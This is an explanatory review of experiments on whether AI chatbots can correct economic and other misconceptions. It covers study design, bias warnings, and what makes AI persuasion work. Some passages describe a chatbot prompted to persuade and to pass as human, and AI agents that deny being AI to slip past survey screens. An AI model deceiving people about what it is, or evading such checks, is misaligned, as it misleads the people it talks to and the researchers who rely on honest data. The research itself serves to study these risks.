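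4. After the conversation they answer both questions again. If they still choose the misconception, their new rating is their score. If they now choose the consensus position, their score is 0.

Suppose someone chooses the statement that tax cuts pay for themselves and rates their agreement at 3. If they choose it again after the conversation but rate their agreement at 1, their score falls by 2 points. If they switch to the economists' statement, their score falls by 3 points.

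Someone who tends to agree can agree with either statement, so the habit no longer favours the misconception. Cruz and colleagues recommend this kind of choice for this reason. The habit can still inflate the rating in the second step, because that step measures agreement with only one statement.

The scoring also gives a person who barely prefers the economists' statement the same 0 as someone who is now certain of it. The choice between statements has no "don't know" option, so someone with no opinion has to guess and may count as misinformed.

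The cut-off is also slightly unclear. The supplement to DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint equates moderate agreement with a score of 3 or higher, which fits a scale numbered from 1 to 5. The middle answer on that scale is 3, which corresponds to 2 on the 0–4 scale, so participants probably started between 2 and 4.

### Comparison groups

The pre-post change is the difference between a person's scores before and after the conversation. It is easy to calculate, but people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the conversation. To measure the conversation's effect, researchers need to know how similar people would have answered without it.

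To measure whether a conversation changed a belief, researchers use a computer to randomly assign people either to talk with the chatbot or to do something else. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in politics, education, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average scores afterwards. Letting people choose whether to talk to the chatbot would not work, because those who chose to might already be more willing to change their minds.

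What the comparison group does determines which other explanations the experiment can rule out:

| Comparison group | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No conversation: people just answer the question twice | Answers would have changed anyway |
| Unrelated conversation or task | People changed because they spent time on a task, got tired or enjoyed talking to a chatbot |
| Writing out their own reasons | People changed because they had to think about why they held the belief |
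| Undirected conversation about the belief | Any discussion with a chatbot would have had the same effect |

To test a conversation against an article containing the same arguments, researchers need a further group that reads the article.

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) used three of the four comparisons in an experiment on personal finance. The 785 participants rated ten common misconceptions, such as the belief that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns, on a scale from −100 to 100. The experiment then focused on the misconception each person had rated highest. A randomly chosen quarter of participants talked with a chatbot that had a corrective instruction, a system prompt to argue against the belief. The others had an undirected conversation, wrote out their own reasons, or defined some financial terms as the unrelated task.

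Random assignment makes groups comparable only if they stay intact. Ross and colleagues dropped anyone in the corrective group who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but had no such rule for the other groups. They kept 76 percent of the corrective group and between 95 and 99 percent of the others. The people they dropped may have been the ones who found the chatbot unconvincing and stopped engaging with it.

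This probably exaggerated the result but can't explain all of it. Belief fell by about 49 points more in the corrective group than in the unrelated-task group. The message rule removed 41 of the 185 people still in the corrective group. Even if those 41 had changed no more than the unrelated-task group, the difference would have been about 38 points.

The comparison with the undirected conversation has a second problem. According to the paper, only the corrective group had a conversation of several turns, although the undirected system prompt also included instructions for handling later questions. If the undirected conversations were shorter, the two groups differed in conversation length as well as in the chatbot's instructions.

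DiGiuseppe and Robison gave all their participants a corrective conversation and randomized the message they read beforehand about ChatGPT's political bias. The control group also had the conversation but received no message about bias. The authors can therefore report a treatment effect for a warning, but only a before-and-after change for the conversation itself, which was a fall of 1.20 points.

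### Standard deviations and confidence intervals

A fall of 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale is hard to compare with a fall of 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so researchers often convert both into standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

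The size of a change in standard deviations depends on which scores the researchers use to calculate the standard deviation. As in the conspiracy-belief experiment, a narrower spread of scores makes the same change look larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison give the fall of 1.20 points as 0.84 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The starting scores all lie between 2 and 4, so their standard deviation can't be above 1. If the researchers had used those scores instead, the same fall would have been at least 1.2 standard deviations.

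An average from one sample also depends on who happened to take part. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true value. The fall of 1.20 points has a standard error of 0.06, which is an estimate of how much the average would vary from sample to sample. The interval extends about two standard errors either side:

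1.20 ± 1.96 × 0.06 = 1.08 to 1.32

If the confidence interval for a change in belief excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the change. But the interval accounts only for chance in who took part. If some of the fall in belief would have happened without any conversation, a larger sample will measure the total fall more precisely without showing how much of it the conversation caused.

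### Regression to the mean

Some of the fall would almost certainly have happened anyway. People who score unusually high once tend to score closer to the average the next time, because part of the high score was luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, which usually differs even between readings taken minutes apart. If a doctor treats only patients with very high readings, many will improve even if the treatment is useless.

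Regression to the mean may also have misled researchers who study drinking. In trials of brief advice about alcohol, people who received no advice often drank less afterwards too, which suggested that being asked about drinking might change behaviour. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, examined 967 people in New Zealand who had answered the same questions six months apart. Scores that were higher the first time tended to fall more, as regression to the mean would predict.

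An invented example shows how this works with the two-stage question. Suppose 100 people pass the screening with an average score of 3.0. Eighty of them really believe the misconception, and would average 3.0 again if a researcher repeated the question. The other 20 have no opinion, but happened to pick the misconception and rate it at 3. Asked again, half of these guessers pick the misconception and score 3, while the other half pick the economists' statement and score 0. Their average falls to 1.5, and the average for all 100 people becomes:

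(80 × 3.0 + 20 × 1.5) / 100 = 2.7

Now suppose a similar group talks to the chatbot and its score falls from 3.0 to 1.8. The pre-post change is 1.2 points, but 0.3 of that would have happened without the conversation. The treatment effect is 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9 points.

Other guessers would have picked the economists' statement the first time. Half of them would pick the misconception if asked again, which would cancel out the fall, but they were screened out and so are not asked again.

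DiGiuseppe and Robison had no group that skipped the conversation, so the size of this effect for the economic misconceptions is unknown. It can be roughly gauged from Ross and colleagues' estimates, which imply that belief fell by about 10 points, from an average of about 56, among people who only defined financial terms. That is about a sixth of the total fall in the corrective group. If the same proportion applied to the economics experiment, about 0.2 points of the 1.20-point change would have happened anyway. This is only a guess, since the topics and scales differ and defining financial terms may itself have made some people reconsider. The share could be higher on subjects such as housing supply, where Elmendorf found that people's answers months apart were about as consistent as guesses.

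A comparison group solves most of the problem, because its members regress to the mean as well. Researchers can also measure the belief more than once before the conversation, or group people by starting score before randomly assigning them. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends both for trials of pain treatments. It also suggests giving each person the treatment and the comparison at different times, but warns that this is impractical if the treatment has a lasting effect. A conversation may permanently change someone's mind, so this last design is unsuitable here.

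Random variation can also make a correction seem to backfire by strengthening the false belief. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues had 920 people across two experiments rate 21 false claims and rate them again three weeks later. Only some of them read corrections after the first rating. No claim backfired more among people who had read the correction than among people who had only rated the claims twice. The claims that seemed to backfire most were generally those people rated least consistently.

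Asking several questions about the same belief gives a more reliable measure, because random errors partly cancel out. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that half of the measures in backfire studies used a single question, but these accounted for 81 percent of the reported backfires. The type of question matters too. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, found a correction that appeared to backfire in people's open-ended answers but not on rating scales.

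### What a capped scale and an average can hide

Someone who starts at 4 on a 0–4 scale can't score any higher, even if a conversation gives them three new arguments for their belief and makes them twice as confident. Someone who starts at 3 can rise by only one point but can fall by three. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and it is worse in studies that select people for strong beliefs. It could hide much of any entrenchment that occurred in the economics experiment.

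A longer scale reduces ceiling effects only somewhat. Ross and colleagues' participants started at about 56 on average, so they could rise 44 points but fall 156. For every 10 points higher they started, participants were about 2 percentage points less likely to become more convinced. Either a ceiling effect or regression to the mean would produce this pattern.

Averages can hide entrenchment even when there is plenty of room on the scale. Suppose that after a conversation, 25 people believe a false claim 20 points more strongly, 25 believe it 20 points less strongly and 50 have not changed their views. The average change is zero, but a quarter of the people became more convinced of the claim.

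Because an average can hide people who became entrenched, Ross and colleagues also counted those whose belief rose by at least 5 points. The average change after the undirected conversations was about the same as after the unrelated task, but noticeably more people became entrenched. This count also needs a comparison group, because belief rose by at least 5 points in about 11 percent of the people who did the unrelated task.

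### Participants who guess the aim

When a chatbot argues against someone's answer for three rounds and a survey then repeats the question, it is fairly obvious what the researchers hope to see. Some people may lower their rating to be helpful, without having changed their mind. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The worry is realistic, because *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* cites research on correcting memories in which "virtually all participants" worked out the aim.

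One check is to ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, and see whether those who guessed correctly changed more. Ross and colleagues used another check in a separate experiment. Each participant talked with a chatbot about a financial misconception and about a statement with no right answer, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs." If people were only being polite, their agreement with both should have fallen by similar amounts. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more, or about 18 after the researchers adjusted for starting beliefs. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, although participants may have guessed that the financial question was the one that mattered.

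Comparing two groups doesn't always remove demand effects. People who read a warning that ChatGPT is biased against their party may conclude that the researchers expect them to resist it. People have less reason to try to please the researchers in a later survey that doesn't mention the conversation.

### Paid participants and AI-written answers

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and paid them about $12 to $13 an hour. They used quotas to match the US population in age, sex and party, and fell slightly short only on older men. Matching on those traits doesn't make the sample typical in other ways. People who earn money from online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than average, and may be more willing to listen to a chatbot.

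Some paid participants also answer carelessly or lie about themselves. In an earlier survey, people who claimed a postgraduate degree seemed the most likely to agree with anything. Cruz and colleagues repeated the survey and found the same pattern on the original platform, but not on a better one that could check people's education against its own records. On the original platform, the pattern was weaker but still present among people who passed every attention check (a question that catches people who aren't reading), so the choice of platform can matter more than the checks.

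A newer problem is that AI may answer the survey in a participant's place. Someone can paste the questions into a chatbot and copy its answers, or leave the whole survey to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself. An experiment full of such participants would measure how one language model responds to another.

To guard against this, DiGiuseppe and Robison ended the survey for anyone who said they were an AI, and removed repeat entries from the same internet address or Prolific account. They also put an optional programming task at the end and encouraged people who didn't know the language to skip it. Few humans attempt such a task, so they excluded anyone who completed it in under seven seconds.

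Asking survey participants whether they are AI can help detect automated responses. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that the survey-taking agents it tested often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for humans. It also recommends telling participants not to use AI, recording their keystrokes and adding attention checks that require a written answer. Ordinary attention checks may no longer be enough, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), because agents can pass tests designed to catch careless humans.

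These screens work less well against someone who is trying to cheat, because an agent told to behave like an ordinary participant could deny being an AI and skip the programming task. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing software easily recognized simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a complete person. The agents still left clues in their behaviour across the survey, and combining these clues improved detection, although careful instructions could remove any one of them. In a chatbot experiment, researchers can also look for such clues in the participant's side of the conversation, because people typing their own replies usually pause, make mistakes and correct them.

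## Telling the chatbot to argue for the economists' view

The most direct test of whether a chatbot can correct economic misconceptions ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, had 2,144 Americans each hold a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, a version of ChatGPT that replies without first working through a problem step by step. The journal PNAS Nexus published the results in October 2026.

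DiGiuseppe had already tested the idea in a pilot with 500 Americans. The chatbot reduced people's belief in economic misconceptions there too, but less so when they thought it favoured the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a pilot result, an average fall in agreement of 0.91 points, to plan the main experiment. They calculated that they needed about 500 people in each of four groups to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference if a warning removed a quarter of the chatbot's effect.

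### The chatbot's instructions

In the system prompt, the researchers told the model it was "a political persuasion expert" and should use whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best. To work out the economists' view, the model only had to identify which of the two survey statements an economist would choose.

Most of the other rules were about form. The model had to open by restating the question and the participant's answer, write at least two or three paragraphs in simple language, and end every reply except the last with a question. It also had to be truthful and not fabricate evidence, though a model may not follow every rule in its prompt. Oddly, the model was also supposed to try to pass as human, even though the researchers had told participants they would be talking to ChatGPT.

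The model had very little information about each person. Unlike in the conspiracy-belief experiment, the system prompt didn't include people's reasons for their belief or how strongly they held it. The model could get someone's reasons only from their replies, so continuing to ask questions was important.

In an invented example, a participant thinks that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing, and rates her agreement at 3 out of 4. In the first round, the chatbot restates her answer and concedes that the limits help people who already have an apartment. It then argues that a landlord who can't raise the rent may sell the apartment or skip repairs, and asks why she favours the limits. She answers that her aunt has lived in the same building for twenty years and couldn't afford to stay there without the limits.

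In the second round, the chatbot now has a reason to respond to. It agrees that the aunt is better off, but points out that landlords in San Francisco cut their supply of rental housing by 15 percent when rent control began to cover their buildings. It asks where someone moving to the city next year would live. The participant replies that landlords are greedy and would squeeze their tenants anyway.

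In the third round, the chatbot uses this objection to support its own case, arguing that a greedy landlord is the most likely to sell when the law caps the rent. It suggests building more homes and helping people like the participant's aunt with the rent. She replies that she still wants her aunt protected but can see that the law doesn't create any apartments.

If she then picks the economists' statement in the survey, her score falls from 3 to 0. Her attitude toward the policy may have barely changed, since she could still vote for rent control for her aunt's sake. An article about rent control could have contained the same facts, but its author couldn't have known that her main concern was her aunt.

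### How far people moved

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen before their conversation. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on the 0–4 scale, or 30 percent of its length. Among people who had agreed strongly at the start (a score of 3 or higher), 34.4 percent either chose the economists' statement after the conversation or no longer agreed with the misconception at all, which DiGiuseppe and Robison counted as a complete reversal.

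All four groups had a persuasive conversation, so both figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, and they include some regression to the mean. But the fall is large enough that the conversation probably caused most of it.

Agreement fell among both Democrats and Republicans and across the six topics. The table, based on the supplement to DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, shows how much higher or lower agreement was after the conversation for each of the other topics than for "Buy American". The researchers adjusted these differences for people's starting agreement and for which message they had seen. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

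| Topic | Agreement compared with "Buy American" (points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and jobs | +0.30 | 0.04 to 0.55 |
| Rent control | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Trade deficits | −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.26 |
| Tax cuts | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Household budgets | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.12 |

Only the immigration belief stands out, as the most resistant of the six. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because with five comparisons, one interval could easily exclude zero by chance. In addition, people discussed only misconceptions they already held, so those who talked about immigration may have been harder to persuade on any subject.

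### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

The other three groups read a message about ChatGPT before they talked to it. One read a general note that AI systems aim for balance but can't be perfectly neutral. The other two read an out-party bias warning, which is a warning that the chatbot leans towards the political party the user opposes.

The light version of this warning was about training data. Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material in the mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it had learned from a lot of right-leaning material on cable news, X and conservative websites. The heavy version added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photo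 of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photo of him with Trump. The researchers used only true facts and real photos.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement (points) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General note about bias | about 1.17 | about 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero |
| Light out-party warning | 0.93 | 23 percent |
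| Heavy out-party warning | 0.86 | 28 percent |

The loss from the heavy warning is the difference between the two falls, divided by the fall without a warning:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20 = 28 percent

The confidence interval for the heavy warning runs from 16 to 40 percent, and for the light warning from 9 to 35 percent. The two warnings' effects are too close to tell apart, so the details about Altman may have added little. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of strong believers reversed completely, compared with 22.1 percent with the heavy warning, so the warning prevented about one in eight from doing so.

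The difference of 0.34 points is a treatment effect, but the published 28 percent is less reliable because it divides that difference by the change from before to after the conversation. If 0.2 points of the fall would have happened anyway, the conversation moved unwarned people by 1.00 points and warned people by 0.66, and the warning would have removed 34 percent of the persuasion. The published figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

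The general note had no effect, but it was largely reassuring. It described the training data as diverse and mentioned that companies use various techniques to reduce bias. A blunter warning that didn't mention a party might have worked too, so the result doesn't show that people only mind a chatbot's bias when it favours the other side.

Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both out-party warnings made this view more common in both parties and largely closed the gap. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The light warning was also worded slightly differently for each party, as only the Republican version included a clause about the systems being designed to be neutral.

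The researchers found no clear difference in how well the warnings worked depending on people's strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party, trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. Whether the misconception fitted the person's party did not seem to matter either. That last result is doubtful, however, because the researchers counted Republicans who think trade deficits are bad as going against their party, which is hard to reconcile with President Trump's tariffs.

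The heavy warning also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. They rated its arguments as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10. The drop in willingness could matter more outside an experiment than the loss of persuasion. Participants were paid to have the conversation, but someone at home who thinks ChatGPT favors the other party may never start one.

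Such suspicions may become more common. Most people in the group without a warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but Trump has issued an order against "woke AI" and some left-wing organizers have started a campaign called QuitGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with an experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in which a hostile and uncivil setting cut the effect of factual information from 6 percentage points to 3. The warning in their own study was milder, a few paragraphs of calm text before the conversation.

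### Why warned people moved less

Before running the experiment, the researchers thought of three ways a warning might work. People might stop making an effort and write less. They might keep writing but dismiss the chatbot's evidence. Or they might argue back.

The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, read two conversations at a time and decide which of the two humans was more argumentative. Judging which of two people argues more is easier than giving each a consistent mark out of ten. Being argumentative meant disputing the chatbot's claims, demanding justification or offering counter-arguments. The researchers paired each of 2,010 usable conversations with 30 others at random, for a total of 60,300 comparisons, and then repeated the process for dismissiveness.

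They then converted the verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. If two conversations have scores a and b, the probability that the judge picks the first as more argumentative is:

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two conversations with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. The researchers use a computer to find the scores that best fit all the verdicts, and can then compare the average score of people who read a warning with that of people who didn't.

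People who read the heavy warning wrote more, and more argumentatively, than the unwarned group. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, though the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, since people who merely distrusted the chatbot could have ignored it.

Motivated reasoning is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but they don't rule out that the warning simply made people more cautious. Someone who hears that a financial adviser earns a commission will probably ask harder questions, even with no loyalty to a rival adviser. If party loyalty were driving the response, strong partisans should also have reacted more to the warning than weak ones. The researchers found no such difference, although their subgroups were small. The arguing may also not be why people changed their views less, since someone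 who finds a chatbot unconvincing has more to argue about.

### Whether people discount an AI as a source

DiGiuseppe argued before the main experiment that chatbots are persuasive partly because people see them as having no party and no agenda. This is a claim about source credibility, or how people's opinion of a speaker affects whether they believe the message. Other researchers have tested it by using the same chatbot and changing only what participants believed they were talking to. None of these experiments was about economic misconceptions.

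Natasha Goel and colleagues, in *Artificial Influence?*, recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those who had a conversation all talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but it was labeled as either ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey-taker who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their belief under every label, and 29 percent switched to the accurate statement. The expert label had a larger effect than the survey-taker label, but the ChatGPT label did not. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, adds that the conversations did not shift Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

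In Goel and colleagues' study, participants who considered AI more objective were not noticeably easier for the chatbot to persuade. This seems to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, who ran a stronger test by randomly varying how people viewed the chatbot. Goel and colleagues only measured how objective people thought AI was, and people who trust AI differ from people who don't in many other ways that could hide an effect.

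In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether it mattered if people were told they were talking to an AI or to an expert. The 955 participants believed either a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. After two rounds, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims, and the label made no significant difference. About a fifth of the expert group suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

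These two experiments disagree less than they appear to. Goel and colleagues found that an expert beat a fellow survey-taker by a statistically significant margin and that ChatGPT didn't. This doesn't establish that an expert beats ChatGPT, because the expert's result could be just above the threshold for significance and ChatGPT's just below it.

A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with Boissin's. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the US and UK who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The second group also rated their partner as more neutral.

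Part of that gap may come from who stayed in the sample. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the people in the AI group, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. The neutrality ratings are also ambiguous, because participants gave them after the conversation and may have rated a partner as more neutral if that partner had convinced them. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is involved, and that the public had grown warier of AI since Boissin's experiment. If wariness explains the difference between the two experiments, older experiments will overstate how well a chatbot can persuade people today.

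Labelling a chatbot as foreign made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded people. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that their chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, though it was the same OpenAI model in both cases. It argued against their view of government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, people were less inclined to think that the "Chinese" chatbot had good intentions. But it changed their views about as much as the "American" one did, and they didn't offer more counter-arguments to it.

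Liu and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out an effect like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. It could exclude only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations, and the heavy out-party warning had an effect of 0.22. Participants who read that a chatbot was Chinese also had no particular reason to think it would be wrong about social media, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's out-party warnings told people that the chatbot might be slanted on the kind of question they were about to discuss.

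### Warning people about AI persuasion in general

A warning can also reduce persuasion without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a short message that others can prompt a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they estimate that such warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent).

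In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued for or against denser housing. In the second, Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, argued about one of 15 political questions, including whether to limit imports and whether to raise the minimum wage. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This specific warning worked no better than the general one, so knowing that a chatbot might promote one side seems to be enough.

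The 48 percent loss is smaller in absolute terms than the 28 percent loss from the heavy out-party warning, because the chatbots in these experiments had less effect to begin with. Without a warning, they moved people by an estimated 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points. The heavy out-party warning removed 0.34 points on a four-point range, equivalent to 8.5 points out of 100.

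Dividing 2.1 by 8.4 also gives 25 percent, not 48, because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic and type of argument and then averaged those, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is a reasonable way to combine topics on which the chatbot's effect varied a lot, but "roughly one-half" doesn't describe the average number of points lost.

The results differ most clearly on general warnings. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked, while the general note in the economics experiment had no effect. The wording probably explains much of this, since Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation and the note mostly described efforts to avoid bias. The subject may also matter, because most of Orchinik and Rand's questions were about policy attitudes, with reasonable arguments on both sides. They caution that warnings may work differently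 on factual beliefs.

The experiments also differ on whether a warning damages trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop, while the heavy out-party warning lowered trust slightly. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning designed to discredit AI as a source lowered general trust in AI-generated information. But trust may not determine whether people change their minds. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people played a language model in training. The exercise made them harder for an AI to persuade but did not change how much they said they trusted AI.

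DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the position that most economists hold, so the people who resisted it best also kept more of their false belief.

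## What in a conversation changes minds, and whether truth helps

A chatbot that talks someone out of a belief about rent control supplies facts, replies to the person's own reasons and picks words the person can follow. Knowing which of these changes minds would help predict whether the same methods can also persuade people of false claims. Most experiments on this have used political issues, election rumours or conspiracy theories. The only one covered here that tried to correct misconceptions about money was on personal finance, so some findings may not carry over to economic policy.

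### The number of facts

The largest experiments are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

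Each system prompt contained one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result of the eight. Two well-known strategies did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experiences and listens without judging.

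The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. "San Francisco landlords cut their supply of rental housing by 15 percent" would count as a claim, but "rent control is unfair to newcomers" would not. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Differences in information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the set-ups they tested. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims. Telling a chatbot to use facts may also make it write longer replies or sound more confident.

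A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they persuaded more. Nobody told the people on the other side of the conversation whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

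The AI won easily, so the researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also tested a version of the AI that had to match the length of human replies and the time humans took to send them.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect (points out of 100) |
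|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

The restriction removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters (the confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from −1.7 to 1.6 points) and reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People found the restricted AI's arguments weaker and felt they learned less from it. They felt less understood too, but that rating fell only about half as much. The AI therefore seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by telling people more.

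The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or did something else that worked. The restriction also changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered most.

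Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without evaluating what is on it. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. If the last one is, a long list of bad arguments for a false claim could persuade people about as well as a long list of good arguments against it.

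### Conversation or article

Some participants in the 2025 experiments read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Conversation was therefore roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive. But seven rounds with a chatbot usually contain much more than 200 words, so conversation may have been more persuasive simply because it included more facts.

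In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test by presenting the same facts in an article and in a conversation. The study involved 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US presidential election. Some read articles written by GPT-4o rebutting rumours about votes by non-citizens and dead people on the voter rolls. Others covered the same material in a scripted conversation with a chatbot running on the same model. Everyone then read real news articles that repeated the rumours.

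Taken together, the chatbot and the articles reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with material on unrelated topics. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better, but the articles reduced belief about as much. The chatbot had a larger estimated effect on trust in the election, however.

The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the formats, because the researchers assigned only 624 people to the articles. Scaling their published standard error to a group of that size gives a margin of about 0.33 points either way for that difference. This margin is as large as the whole effect, so the experiment might not have detected a difference even if the chatbot were twice as effective as an article. Also, 31 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages, so many of them barely had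 a conversation.

Pooling smaller studies doesn't settle the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares only eight studies of single messages with four of conversations, and reports no significant difference.

The evidence fits the idea that conversation helps mostly by holding people's attention longer and giving them more facts. The benefit of answering people's own objections is much less clear. A thorough article might correct the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves nearly as well as a conversation would, if people read it to the end.

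### Tailoring the argument to the person

In the invented conversation about rent control, the chatbot had to ask questions to learn about the participant's aunt. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving the chatbot this kind of information in advance. The simplest was to add people's starting opinions and written reasons to the system prompt. The other two involved training models on such information, together with details such as age, gender and party. On average, this tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point.

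Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in an experiment with 900 participants. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about its partner had 81 percent higher odds of persuading them than humans without that information. This apparently much larger benefit combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 already had over humans.

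Chatbots in the 2025 experiments were only slightly more persuasive when they had personal information in advance. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot would therefore probably have been only slightly more persuasive if its system prompt had included people's reasons. Responding to people may still matter, because even the chatbots without personal information could read and answer each message.

### The choice of model and its instructions

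Larger models are generally more persuasive, but training after the initial stage can matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would increase its persuasive effect by 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points.
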